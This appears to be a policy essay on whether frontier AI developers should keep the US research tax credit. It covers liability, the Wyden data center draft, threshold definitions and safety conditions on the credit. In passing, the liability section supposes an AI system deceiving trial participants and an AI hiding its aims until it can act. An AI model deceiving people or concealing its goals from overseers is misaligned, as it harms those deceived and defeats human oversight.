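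The comparison with AI is also loose. A tax inspector can tell a solar panel from a coal furnace, but the same advance in reasoning may help an AI system find both a new drug and a new poison. Clancy quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs." Von Neumann thought, though, that governments could keep some dangerous research apart for perhaps five years, which would be a long time in AI.

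Safety research may be closer to a different version of the model, in which scientists can either make machines more productive or make existing ones pollute less. Work on controlling a powerful AI system likewise makes that system safer without replacing it. In this version, the government can still prevent a disaster by subsidizing research that reduces pollution, but it has to keep paying the subsidy forever, and growth is slower because fewer scientists work on productivity.

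Finally, the tax in the model falls on production. A similar tax on AI sales or use would not cover accidents during development, such as the Hugging Face intrusion.

### When the second instrument is missing

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) applies the two-instrument argument directly to AI. Weil would make developers pay for harm through the courts and would reward spillovers with grants, prizes and tax credits for the kinds of AI development that produce them. He argues that letting developers leave others to bear their risks amounts to a poorly targeted subsidy for innovation.

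Weil prefers liability to a tax because the government could hardly set the tax. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but nobody can measure how much one decision at an AI company adds to the risk of a disaster. A mistake in the tax also matters for the subsidy. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that a corrective tax set below the true harm leaves the rest unpriced. If a dollar of research does $1 of harm and the tax is 40 cents, the other 60 cents still belongs in h.

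Courts can judge the harm after it happens, but they can't collect damages for the largest catastrophes, so Weil would make developers pay for near misses. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and deceives 100 people into taking part, each of whom suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that using such a system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, which is split among the victims, so each receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. A developer that expects such verdicts has a reason to prevent the catastrophe.

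This would require changing American law. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to let them exceed ordinary damages by such a large multiple. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could make the change. He would also require developers to carry insurance, so that a cautious insurer charges them for the risk before anything goes wrong.

The method fails if the worst dangers give no warning. An AI system that hides its aims until it can act on them would produce no near miss for a jury to consider. Liability also can't address harm that a developer causes indirectly through competition. If one developer's progress pushes a second to cut corners, and the second one's model injures someone, holding the first developer liable would be neither appropriate nor feasible, according to a post by the legal research group LawAI.

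A government could instead collect the money in advance. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the state act as insurer of last resort and that developers pay a fee based on their risk. The fee would give them a reason to be careful before any disaster. But neither a government nor a company could pay claims after human extinction, so the fee would work as a tax on risk, and somebody would still have to estimate that risk.

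When the second instrument is missing or covers only part of the harm, the subsidy has to account for the uncovered part. Acemoglu and colleagues work out only the reverse case, in which the government can't subsidize clean research and the carbon tax usually has to rise to partly make up for the missing subsidy. They also write that research subsidies or profit taxes alone could avert an environmental disaster if clean inputs are a good enough substitute for dirty ones. A research subsidy is therefore a legitimate tool for limiting harm when better ones are unavailable.

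However, withdrawing the subsidy is a very weak tool in this case. If the true harm is $14.30 per dollar, taking away 5.5 cents corrects less than half a percent of it. The government would save money and stop encouraging something harmful, but it would still need regulation to deal with the danger itself.

Defenders of the credit can also reply that a missing tax or law is a reason to pass one. Regulation can work where liability can't, because a rule requiring developers to test or secure a model applies before harm occurs. This is a good argument against relying on the credit as a safety policy, but a much weaker one for continuing to pay the credit in the meantime, unless b − m is large enough to outweigh the harm that no other law yet covers.

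### Lower rates for the largest spenders

Congress might also pay a lower rate on very large amounts of research, which would reduce the credit for frontier developers without requiring a judgement about AI. Akcigit and colleagues provide some support for this. They study a government that wants to subsidize research for its spillovers but can't tell which companies are good at research. A company's size, age, industry, finances and past research spending together predicted only about 30% of the variation in the quality of its patents, measured by how often later patents cite them.

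They fitted a model to data on American firms and their patents, and calculated the best policy a government could follow without this knowledge. They then measured how much of that policy's benefit simpler policies would achieve. Current American policy, which they approximate as a 23% tax on profits and a 19% subsidy for research from all federal programs together, achieves 18% of the benefit. The best flat tax and flat subsidy together achieve 89%. Keeping the tax flat but letting the subsidy rate fall as a company does more research raises this to 97.3%.

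With a falling rate, for example, the government might pay 10% on a company's first $100 million of research, 5% on the next $900 million and 1% on everything above $1 billion. A company that spends $50 million would get $5 million, the same as under a flat 10% rate. One that spends $57 billion would get $615 million instead of $5.7 billion, and only one cent for its next dollar of research.

The rate falls mainly because the most productive companies can turn a given amount of spending into much better inventions, so letting them keep more of the profit from their inventions is more effective than paying for more of their spending. A subsidy for spending rewards a company whether or not the research produces anything. Spillovers have little to do with the falling rate. When Akcigit and colleagues remove them from the model, the same kind of policy still gets 97.4% of the possible gain.

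The best policy therefore still gives highly productive companies more total encouragement than others, mostly through light taxes on their profits. The model does not support cutting the credit for the largest spenders while also raising the tax on their profits. The falling rate also brings only a modest improvement, about eight percentage points, because most of the gain over current policy comes from setting better flat rates.

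The case for a lower rate for frontier developers is somewhat stronger than the model of Akcigit and colleagues implies, because it leaves out business stealing and harm to outsiders, both of which would lower the right subsidy for an AI race. Large firms also respond less to tax breaks, so a lower rate for them would save a lot of money and lose little research. But Bloom and colleagues found larger spillovers from big firms, which is a reason not to cut the rate to zero.

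But size is only a rough guide to danger. Training the most capable models is expensive, so a credit rate that falls with size would be lower for the companies that do most of this training. It would also be lower for large drug makers, whose research may be exactly what the credit is meant to support, while a small, reckless AI developer would keep the full rate.

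## Excluding frontier AI from the research credit

A credit that shrinks with size treats a drug maker and an AI developer alike. Congress could instead exclude AI specifically, and Senator Wyden's draft bill comes close to doing so. But the draft addresses data centers rather than frontier developers, so most AI researchers' wages may still qualify for the credit.

### What the Wyden draft would do

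The draft grew out of an August white paper, the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026). The staff argued that demand for data centers is so strong that tax incentives to build them are wasteful, and proposed ending three such incentives for new data centers. The first, bonus depreciation, lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment at once. The second, the Opportunity Zone program, cuts capital gains tax on investments in certain poorer areas. The third is the favorable treatment of rent paid to real estate investment trusts (REITs), property companies that avoid corporate tax on income they pass on to shareholders.

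The research credit was not on that list. On August 31, the consumer group Public Citizen asked the committee to consider revoking it too, in its *Response to Senator Wyden’s Data Center Public Investment excise tax proposal* (2026). The reports about Meta's chips followed a month later. The draft Wyden released on October 23 added the credit to the list, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions* (2026).

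That announcement doesn't specify which costs lose the credit, how large a data center must be, or whether researchers' wages still count. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, mentions a threshold of 25 megawatts of peak electricity demand, but only for the REIT rule. *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026), an article by the law firm Akin, describes the draft as stripping "data center investments" of the credit. This suggests that the rule covers the cost of facilities and that a developer could still claim the wages of people who design models in an ordinary office, but that depends on the bill's definitions.

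Excluding frontier AI from the credit would affect a lot of money. A hypothetical developer has steady qualifying expenses of $10 billion a year: $4 billion in wages for model researchers, $4 billion in rented computing, and $2 billion in data centers that it claims as experiments. Its credit is now about $550 million a year.

| What the exclusion covers | Spending that loses the credit | Credit lost each year |
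|---|---|---|
| Building data centers | $2 billion | $110 million |
| Building data centers and renting computers in them | $6 billion | $330 million |
| All research by a company that operates data centers | $10 billion | $550 million |

The narrowest version would rule out little beyond claims like Meta's, because the credit already excludes equipment that a company depreciates. No version would end the immediate deduction for research, which isn't among the four tax breaks Cato counts in the draft.

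The draft would also tax data center operators on their gross receipts, meaning revenue before any costs. The staff had suggested a low single-digit rate. The draft leaves the rate open but makes it higher for data centers that the largest cloud companies use, according to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026). Even a low rate can take a large share of profit. If an operator makes $10 in profit on every $100 of revenue, a 3% tax takes $3 of that $10.

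A company that trains its own models in its own data center earns no revenue from the data center that could be taxed. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff therefore proposed a minimum based on the data center's operating costs plus a normal profit. As an example, they would apply it to operators with more than $25 billion of data center assets. It would also cover any data center that does more than half its work for a customer that spends at least $2 billion a year on data center services. Many frontier developers probably spend that much.

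### Bills that leave the credit alone

Most of the competing bills are about equipment or land. The U.S. Senate's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July, would deny bonus depreciation to AI data centers unless they met an environmental standard. Representative Kristen McDonald Rivet's bill would deny bonus depreciation to data centers above 50 megawatts and bar them from Opportunity Zones.

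| Proposal | Ends bonus depreciation | Ends Opportunity Zone benefits | Ends the research credit | New federal tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyden (Democrat) | Yes | Yes | Yes | On data center revenue |
| Warner (Democrat) | Yes | No | No | None |
| McDonald Rivet (Democrat) | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| Hawley (Republican) | No | Yes | No | None |
| Gallego (Democrat) | Yes | Yes | No | 10% of data center revenue |

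A bill from Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, would tax away any state and local subsidies for large AI data centers. Mayer Brown lists it among the bills that would end bonus depreciation, but Akin describes its provision excluding them from federal incentives as a "sense of Congress," a statement without legal force.

Taking away the research credit would raise revenue in the long run, while the depreciation bills would mostly collect taxes sooner. The Tax Foundation estimates that Warner's bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, but points out that changing the timing of deductions does not raise revenue in the long run.

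These bills may also share a gap. If the IRS accepts that a data center is a pilot model, its owner might deduct the chips as research costs and not need bonus depreciation.

### The prospects after the elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Wyden will become chairman of the Finance Committee. Akin reports that voters favored limits on data centers in 52 of the 53 local ballot measures decided by mid-November. But their complaints were mainly about electricity bills and construction in their own towns, and few were probably thinking about the research credit.

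Mayer Brown thinks Congress is unlikely to pass any of the bills on its own but could add one to a bill that it has to pass. For instance, Congress must find more than $100 billion to renew the highway program and must raise the debt limit in the second half of 2027. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Akin expects the Democrats to have 55 or 56 seats, so they would need four or five Republicans. They would also need President Trump's signature, or two thirds of both chambers to override his veto, so the most likely route is a bill he wants for other reasons.

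The research credit provision is one of the parts of the package less likely to survive. Several bills, including Republican ones, would end Opportunity Zone benefits for data centers, but only Wyden's would end the credit. Akin says Wyden released the draft with the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, and Senators Bennet and Warren, but the Senate Finance Committee names them only as co-sponsors of a companion bill on unemployment insurance. Some Republicans have shown interest in the credit. Representative Greg Steube joined three Democrats in leading an October 14 letter that asked the Treasury to examine claims for data center costs. But the letter was about enforcing the present rules, which is easier to support than a new exclusion.

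### What a developer would lose on $100

Suppose a profitable developer spends another $100 on research in the United States. Losing the credit costs it about $5.50. Going back from expensing to the five-year schedule costs it about $3.60 at an 8% discount rate, a little more than the $3.10 calculated earlier at a lower rate.

The last row of the table shows the depreciation bills for comparison. Without bonus depreciation, a company deducts the cost of a computer over six tax years and deducts just over half of it in the first two.

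| Tax break lost | What the $100 buys | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Research credit | Wages or qualifying rented computing | $5.50 |
| Research expensing | Any domestic research | $3.60 |
| Both | Wages or qualifying rented computing | $9.10 |
| Bonus depreciation | Chips | $2.60 |

With later years discounted at 8%, the credit is worth about $6.30 instead of $5.50.

These marginal figures understate how much cash a fast-growing developer loses at first. If its qualifying expenses have just reached $10 billion after averaging $5 billion over the previous three years, its credit this year is about $830 million, compared with $550 million for a company that has been spending $10 billion each year.

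Congress would also have to take the excluded spending out of the base. A company might spend $10 billion on AI and $5 billion on other research every year. If the AI spending dropped out of this year's expenses but stayed in earlier years', the base would be $7.5 billion. That is more than the $5 billion that still counted, so the company would get no credit for its other research. Current law already requires companies to count expenses the same way in both periods, so a careful draft could avoid this.

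### Defining frontier AI for a tax law

Section 41 already excludes copying, routine surveys, adaptation for one customer, the social sciences, research done abroad, research that someone else pays for, and work done after commercial production begins. Software for a company's own administration qualifies only if it is unusually innovative. These exclusions depend on what the work is, where it happens or who pays for it, rather than on how dangerous the result might be, so Congress would need a new kind of definition to exclude frontier AI.

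A rule based on a facility's power use is the easiest to check because power is metered, but lawmakers disagree on the threshold. Warner's U.S. Senate bill uses 25 megawatts, another bill in the U.S. Congress uses 50, and an electricity tax in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act* (2026) starts at one. If an AI chip of the kind sold in 2023 needs about 1.5 kilowatts with its cooling, one megawatt runs fewer than 700 of them, which a university might own. Any of these thresholds could also cover a data center that forecasts weather. To avoid this, Warner's bill requires at least 20% AI use, according to the Tax Foundation, which considers such thresholds arbitrary. The same chips can stream video by day and train a model at night, so an operator could avoid the 20% threshold by keeping its AI use at 19%.

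A facility threshold would also miss most of the people involved, since a researcher who designs a training method may never visit a data center. Developers could also build several sites just below the threshold, unless the law adds them together. The permitting bill described in Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026) combines sites under common control, with a threshold of 20 megawatts, and excludes computers that are merely ancillary to another business.

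Training computation is closer to what people mean by frontier AI. The FRONTIER Act uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, as does California's 2025 law on frontier AI. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would take 69 million hours to reach that threshold, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. A 24-megawatt data center could do it in six months, so a model could exceed the computation threshold even if the data center fell below Warner's.

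A threshold set at a fixed number of operations will cover less remarkable models as computing gets cheaper. If the price fell by 30% a year, the $140 million training run would cost about $23 million after five years. The threshold can also cover a very large scientific model with no general abilities, unless the law is limited to general-purpose AI. It misses a smaller model that learned from a stronger one, and a developer could deliberately train such a model to stay under the threshold.

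The bigger problem is deciding which spending to exclude once a model crosses the threshold. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's $5 billion in research computing in 2024. If all of that computing qualified for the credit, excluding the final runs would cost a company with such a budget about $28 million a year, and excluding the experiments as well would cost it $275 million. But a company may run those experiments years before it knows whether the finished model will cross the threshold, so Congress would need a way to reclaim credits it had already paid. Denying the credit for all of the company's research would avoid that difficulty, but Alphabet, for example, would then lose the credit for its work on driverless cars.

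Revenue alone is a poor test because it would also cover large companies that don't develop frontier AI, such as tractor makers. California combines it with computation and puts the heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That spares small developers but misses well-funded companies without products, such as Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory founded in 2024 that raised billions of dollars before it had a product. A sharp cutoff also encourages developers to manipulate their revenue. A developer that spends a steady $1 billion a year on research would lose $55 million a year by exceeding the cutoff, so it might postpone a $2 million sale to stay below it. Splitting the company into subsidiaries wouldn't help, because the research credit already treats companies under common control as one. However, a laboratory with several outside owners, none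 holding a majority, might still be counted separately.

Spending on computing would be a better measure of size than revenue. The $2 billion threshold that Wyden's staff suggested for large data center customers would apply to a laboratory with no sales, though it would also cover a big streaming service.

An exclusion based on the purpose of the research would fit the argument about harm most closely. Congress could exclude research meant to make general-purpose AI more capable and leave the credit unchanged for everything else. But an engineer who makes training more stable improves both the next model's abilities and its reliability. Companies write the project descriptions that the IRS reads, and describing such work as reliability research would cost much less than the credit is worth. Chinese firms have relabeled ordinary spending as research, which suggests that companies would relabel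 their AI work too.

The least bad rule would probably use computation and spending to identify frontier AI companies, then deny them the credit for all work on general-purpose models, including wages and early experiments. The IRS would still have to separate AI projects from other projects within the same company. That is easier than deciding which AI projects are dangerous, and companies already have to document their claims project by project.

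### The case for repealing the credit for everyone

The Cato Institute agrees that the research credit is a subsidy but wants Congress to repeal it for every firm. Cato argues that denying the credit to one industry leaves the preference in place for all the others. It defends bonus depreciation as neutral treatment, the same argument Michel makes about expensing. It also defends REITs as a partial fix for the double taxation of company profits.

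Many critics of the data center proposals have made a similar point about equal treatment. The tax reporter Maureen Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, finds that tax neutrality is a common theme among experts across the policy spectrum. Roundtable Weekly's *Senate Proposal Would Impose Tax Penalties on Data Centers* (2026) gives the property industry's version, that data center costs would have to be deducted more slowly than the costs of other buildings and equipment.

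The case for equal tax treatment is stronger for depreciation than for the research credit, because the right credit rate depends on the research's spillovers and harms. If frontier AI research does harm that no other law covers, giving it the same credit rate as battery research isn't neutral.

Repealing the credit for every firm would remove it even where the evidence for it is strongest, since typical past R&D appears to justify a subsidy far larger than 5.5 cents on the dollar. General repeal would save the government much more than excluding frontier AI, up to the $188.9 billion the credit costs over five years, and the IRS would not have to define frontier AI. Someone who distrusts the spillover estimates, or expects lobbyists to win loopholes in any definition, could reasonably prefer general repeal.

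Cato's stronger complaint is that lawmakers are inconsistent. Wyden and the committee's Republican chairman, Mike Crapo, both support extending a tax credit for chip factories, which now pays 35% of the investment. Cato Institute's *CHIPS Act Tax Credit* estimates that making it permanent could cost between $125 billion and $325 billion in total, and argues that it subsidizes the data center boom lawmakers are trying to restrain. Supporters can answer that the factory credit is meant to bring chip production to the United States. Still, it is odd to worry about a 5.5% subsidy for using chips in research while extending a 35% subsidy for making them.

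### Whether the research would move abroad

The Tax Foundation warns that the data center proposals may drive AI investment overseas. Research does move in response to tax breaks, at least between American states. The economist Daniel Wilson found in *Beggar Thy Neighbor?* (2009) that states' research credits increased research within the state, but nearly all of the increase came at the expense of other states.

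Leaving the country is harder, and American tax law already discourages it. Research abroad earns no credit and goes on the 15-year deduction schedule. At 8%, the slower deductions cost a company about $8.50 on each $100 of research. Keeping the work at home is therefore worth about $14 today, counting the credit, and would still be worth $8.50 if Congress excluded AI from the credit. (The sum is different if a foreign subsidiary pays for the work under its own country's tax rules.)

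Foreign governments can offer larger research subsidies than the United States. Britain's main scheme is worth about £15 after tax on £100 of a large company's research, nearly three times the American credit. Yet most of the leading developers have kept the bulk of their research in the United States, presumably because the researchers, investors and computing are there. Exclusion could still lead a company that already has laboratories in both countries to do more of its research in Britain, most easily by hiring there rather than moving existing teams.

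Data centers may be more mobile than researchers. Mayer Brown reports that Representative Ted Lieu, the likely chairman of a proposed House committee on AI, has said that blocking construction locally would push it abroad. But blocking data centers altogether is a much bigger obstacle than removing a credit. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff suggest that America's lead in advanced data centers and non-tax barriers may limit how much activity moves abroad, though they say the question needs more work.

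### Whether exclusion would help China

Even if a developer did not relocate, it might do slightly less research without the credit and lose ground to Chinese rivals. At the elasticity of 0.3 estimated for large firms, removing a 5.5% subsidy would cut research by about 1.7%. If progress were proportional to spending, each year's work would then take about six extra days. At an elasticity of 1, it would take 20 extra days.

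Epoch AI's main estimate is that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are about four months behind the best closed ones. Losing 20 days a year for three years would erase half of that lead, and losing six days a year would erase about a seventh. The six-day figure is better supported for companies of this size. Both calculations probably overstate how much the lead would shrink, because Chinese developers learn from American research and would have less to learn from if it slowed.

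China's tax break for research is already more generous than the American credit. A Chinese company can generally deduct twice what it spends on research. The extra deduction saves 25 yuan in tax per 100 yuan spent at the normal 25% rate, or 15 yuan for approved high-technology firms, which pay 15%. American developers are ahead despite this difference, so the credit can hardly be the reason. The Chinese rules also exclude whole industries, including tobacco, hotels and real estate, which shows that a government can run a large research subsidy with exceptions, although those industries are much easier to define than frontier AI.

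Someone who thinks a Chinese lead would be very dangerous could reasonably object to giving up even six days of the U.S. lead. But that objection supports paying for research that would extend the lead, and most of the credit goes to work that developers would do anyway.

### A few cents in a race

The credit's small size also makes it unlikely that exclusion would make AI development safer. In the earlier example of two racing developers, spending $1 billion to hurry was worth $1.5 billion to each. The credit lowers that cost to $945 million, but both companies would still hurry without it. Neither would have a reason to wait unless a charge on that spending exceeded $500 million, or 50 cents on the dollar.

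Exclusion would also affect competitors unevenly. Profitable companies such as Meta would lose money immediately, while a loss-making rival would lose only credits it might never have used. That could help the rival catch up a little, and nobody knows whether a closer race would be more dangerous.

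## Attaching conditions to the credit

Congress could let developers keep the credit on conditions such as testing their models more carefully and reporting accidents. Excluding frontier AI from the credit would save the government money, but it wouldn't make developers do either.

### Proposals to ask for something in return

Senator Warner's data center bill contains a condition of this kind, though for buildings rather than AI models. An AI data center would lose bonus depreciation unless it earned a Gold or Platinum rating under LEED, a private certification scheme for green buildings. The Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency could jointly approve an equivalent standard. The IRS would only have to check for a certificate, not evaluate the data center itself.

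The bill would also make data centers report their electricity and water use, but the tax break doesn't depend on this. Under the U.S. Senate text, an operator that fails to report would keep its bonus depreciation but face a fine of up to $50,000 a day, or up to $100,000 if it knowingly failed to report. The 25-megawatt threshold applies only to the reporting duty, and the tax condition covers AI data centers of any size.

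Bonus depreciation is worth about $2.60 per $100 of chips, so the owner of $1 billion of chips should be willing to spend up to $26 million to earn the rating. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, assume that only 10% of the data centers would have the rating, though they also try 0% and 25%. A companion bill in *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, would weaken Warner's own incentive. It would deny bonus depreciation to AI data centers for five years and spend the money on helping workers change jobs. If both bills passed as the summary describes them, a green rating would earn nothing in those years.

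The Belfer Center's *Supporting a Public Purpose in Research & Development*, a 2021 policy brief by Jake Taylor, deals more directly with the research credit. Taylor objects that a company can claim the credit for work on targeting advertisements or promoting controversial posts, even if the harm to the public outweighs the growth. He would keep the present credit and add a second, based on the number of researchers a company assigns to projects that a government agency has chosen for a public purpose. Start-ups could save the new credit for later years or borrow against it. But a developer that ignored the new credit would still get the ordinary one.

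OpenAI made the most ambitious request for support. In October 2025, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2025), asked the White House science office to work with Congress on extending the tax credit for chip factories to their suppliers, electrical grid equipment, AI servers and AI data centers. He said OpenAI planned to invest more than $400 billion in data centers over three years. At its 35% rate, the credit on $400 billion would be worth up to $140 billion, though some costs, such as land, wouldn't qualify.

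*OpenAI's Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism* (Bloomberg Government, 2025), by Andrew Leahey, opposes this request. Leahey accepts that governments may support an industry but wants enforceable terms. Companies would report their energy use and emissions, help pay for the grid, share revenue with local communities, disclose their state and local tax deals, and return the money if the promised jobs didn't appear. He later supported OpenAI's narrower request about rented computers. The two positions are compatible because that request was for equal treatment under an existing credit, while the one he opposed was for a large new subsidy. His conditions address the local costs of data centers, so Congress would need different ones for the dangers of frontier research.

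### Conditions for frontier AI

A condition for a tax credit has to be something a company either did or didn't do by a certain date. "Develop AI safely" fails this test. The table sketches five conditions that could pass it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that works with developers on testing their models, could check whether companies met them.

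| Condition | Who would check | What would count as a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Auditors whom a federal agency approves and assigns | Withholding records, or leaving a serious fault unfixed after a deadline |
| Incident reports | The agency that receives them, helped by tips from staff | Reporting late, or leaving out important facts |
| A published safety framework | CAISI for the contents, auditors for whether the company follows it | Omitting a required subject, or departing from the framework without saying so |
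| Security standards | Approved security inspectors | Failing an inspection and not correcting the fault in time |
| Access for government testers | The agency that runs the tests | Not handing over a working model by the due date |

Access for testers is the easiest condition to define. Warner has proposed requiring it in a separate bill, with no link to taxes. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights, and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. The agency could offer advice but couldn't block the release. A tax condition could use the same deadline.

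The other conditions need more care. If a developer lost its credit over an accident like the Hugging Face intrusion, it would have a strong reason to hide the next one, so the penalty should be for failing to report. A company that loses money for breaking its own safety framework will promise as little as possible, so the law would have to specify the framework's minimum contents. Inspectors have to judge a developer's defenses directly, because a model can be stolen from a careful developer and a careless one may be lucky.

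A safety auditor hired by developers and dependent on them for its fees would have a conflict of interest much like EY's over Meta's data centers.

Some of these conditions would also duplicate existing law. California already requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, so a federal condition would mainly add loss of the credit to the penalties they face for not complying.

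### Taking money back under the CHIPS Act

The CHIPS Act of 2022 supports American chip factories through grants and the tax credit that OpenAI wanted to widen. Both restrict recipients from expanding chip production in China and a few other countries. Under the IRS's *Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit Rules Under Sections 48D and 50* (2024), a company that makes a significant expansion there within ten years must repay the entire credit, unless it abandons the expansion within 45 days of a warning. The rules make exceptions for older types of chip. The Treasury had to work with the Commerce and Defense Departments, which know more about chips than tax officials do, to define a significant expansion.

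NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that a company receiving a grant may not build a new factory in those countries or add production space that raises an existing factory's capacity by more than 5% over ten years. (Again, the rules are looser for older chips.) If a factory could process 100,000 silicon wafers a year when the company signed its agreement, the limit is 105,000. Officials can check this limit by counting wafers, but they have no comparable unit for the safety of an AI model.

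The tax condition is powerful because the credit is large and even an unprofitable company can use it. A company that builds a $10 billion factory can receive $3.5 billion, in cash if it owes no tax, so it should give up any foreign expansion that would earn it less than that.

The grants also show how conditions can change after a company accepts them. By January 2025, the Commerce Department had awarded $30.7 billion to 19 companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act*. GAO's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026) reports that the department has since amended the awards of 14 companies. The amendments covered matters such as milestones, workforce activities, and arrangements for sharing equity or profits, according to Manufacturing Dive. The ability to rewrite agreements would be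 useful in a field that changes as fast as AI, but it also lets officials demand things that have little to do with the original purpose. A condition in the tax code is harder to renegotiate because the same rule applies to every company.

Expertise also doesn't guarantee that an agency will keep checking. MeriTalk reports that the auditors found no documented procedures at the Commerce Department for monitoring fraud risks in the program. The finding concerned fraud, not the limits on foreign expansion, but an AI agency could similarly neglect its conditions after approving a developer.

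### Higher credits for better wages

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 attached labor conditions to most of its clean energy credit. Accounting Today's *Treasury finalizes wage, apprenticeship rules for clean energy jobs* describes these incentives as the first federal tax breaks for paying prevailing wages and hiring registered apprentices. (The Labor Department sets the prevailing wage for each kind of construction work in each area.) A project that met the rules could claim a credit of 30% of its cost instead of 6%, according to projectfinance.law's *Final Wage and Apprentice Requirements*. Compliance was therefore worth $24 million in credit to a $100 million solar farm.

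A company that underpays workers can correct the mistake by paying each of them the missing wages with interest and paying the Treasury $5,000 per worker for each year of underpayment. If a builder underpays 40 workers by $2,000 each in one year, it can keep the $24 million by paying about $280,000 plus interest. The cost is much higher if the IRS finds that the company ignored the rules on purpose.

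A similar approach would suit AI. Officials would hesitate to take away a $550 million credit because a report arrived a day late, and if developers know this, the threat would do little to deter them. Suppose instead that a developer received a fifth of its credit, or $110 million, unconditionally and the other $440 million for meeting the conditions. It could then pay a modest charge for a late report and lose the $440 million only for a serious breach.

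Enforcement has been less encouraging. The IRS (2024) planned an agreement under which the Labor Department would help train tax examiners and pass on tips about violations. But in April 2025, more than two and a half years after the law passed, the IRS still hadn't settled how to audit the wage rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *Complex Wage Rules Make Energy Tax Credits Ripe for IRS Audits* (2025). Checking whether a developer has secured its models is far harder than checking a payroll against an official list of wages.

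### When a developer would accept

A developer will accept a condition only if

yearly cost of complying < yearly credit at stake

A company that refuses the condition loses the whole credit, so the relevant amount is the total, not the 5.5 cents on its next dollar of research. Refusing leaves the company in the same position as if it had been excluded from the credit.

The costs in the table are invented. Reports, audits and staff to help testers cost $25 million a year, and much tighter security costs $300 million. A three-week delay costs $1 billion, based on the earlier example in which a month's lead was worth $1.5 billion. The third row discounts the credit at 15% a year.

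| Developer | Value of one year's credit | Reports and audits, $25 million | Security, $300 million | Delay, $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta in 2025 | $3.9 billion | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Profitable, with steady qualifying expenses of $10 billion | $550 million | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |
| Same expenses, but can't use the credit for ten years | $140 million | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
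| Same expenses, but never makes a profit | Nothing | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

Most developers that expect to make money one day would therefore accept conditions that are cheap to meet. Only a company with an exceptionally large credit would accept a condition that slowed it down, and Meta's credit may not stay that large. If the IRS rejected the claims for data centers and the credit fell back to its 2023 level of $0.7 billion, Meta would also refuse the delay. Properly enforcing the present rules would thus reduce the government's leverage over the company.

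Congress could gain more leverage over loss-making developers by paying them the credit in cash, as it does for chip factories. But it would then pay the developer in the last row $550 million a year for $25 million worth of reports and audits.

The developers that most need oversight may also be the most likely to refuse the conditions. A careful company that already hires auditors would collect the credit without changing anything, while a reckless one might find the conditions too expensive and give up the credit. Much of the credit would then pay for precautions companies were already taking, just as it now pays for research they would do anyway. A June 2026 executive order already invites developers to give the government early access to their models. Making that access a condition of the credit would at least mean that developers lose money if they stop providing it.

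### Conditions or regulation

A law requiring audits and tester access would also bind developers with no taxable profit. The government could exclude frontier AI from the credit, require the same precautions, and keep the tax revenue. Delays would also cost developers less under regulation, because none would lose business to a rival if all of them had to wait. A developer that accepts a voluntary condition could lose business to rivals that refuse it.

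But regulation works only if the penalties are large enough to deter developers from breaking it. Warner's bill on tester access sets a minimum fine of $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year, which is about a fifteenth of the $550 million credit. A developer that expects to gain $1 billion by releasing a model early might just pay it. The actual fine could be much higher, but a developer can't be sure of that in advance.

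A condition may also be easier to pass. Under a special budget procedure, the Senate can approve tax changes by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. It passed the Inflation Reduction Act, including its wage rules, this way. But the procedure excludes provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, so detailed safety duties might not qualify.

The IRS is a poor choice to administer these conditions. It has no particular knowledge of AI, it can take a decade to settle a dispute, and confidentiality rules would stop it from telling the public which developers had lost their credit. An expert agency could avoid these problems by publishing a yearly decision on each developer, which the IRS would have to accept. But that agency would be doing nearly all the work of a regulator, and the tax code would supply only the penalty. Conditions are therefore a weak reason to keep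 the credit, but if Congress has already decided to keep it, they are a sensible way to get more for the money.

OpenAI has suggested another way to persuade developers to cooperate. In the same letter that asked for the wider chip credit, Lehane proposed shielding companies that work with CAISI from state laws on the safety and security of frontier models. This would be worth as much to a developer losing money as to Meta, and it would cost the Treasury nothing. But the public would give up duties that states can enforce now, such as California's incident reporting requirement, in return for cooperation that companies could still refuse.

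## Redirecting the credit toward safety research

Even with conditions attached, most of the research credit would pay for making AI systems more capable. Congress could instead offer a higher credit rate for safety research. Like most research, safety research benefits other companies, but it also reduces the harm that AI may do to outsiders, so it warrants a larger subsidy.

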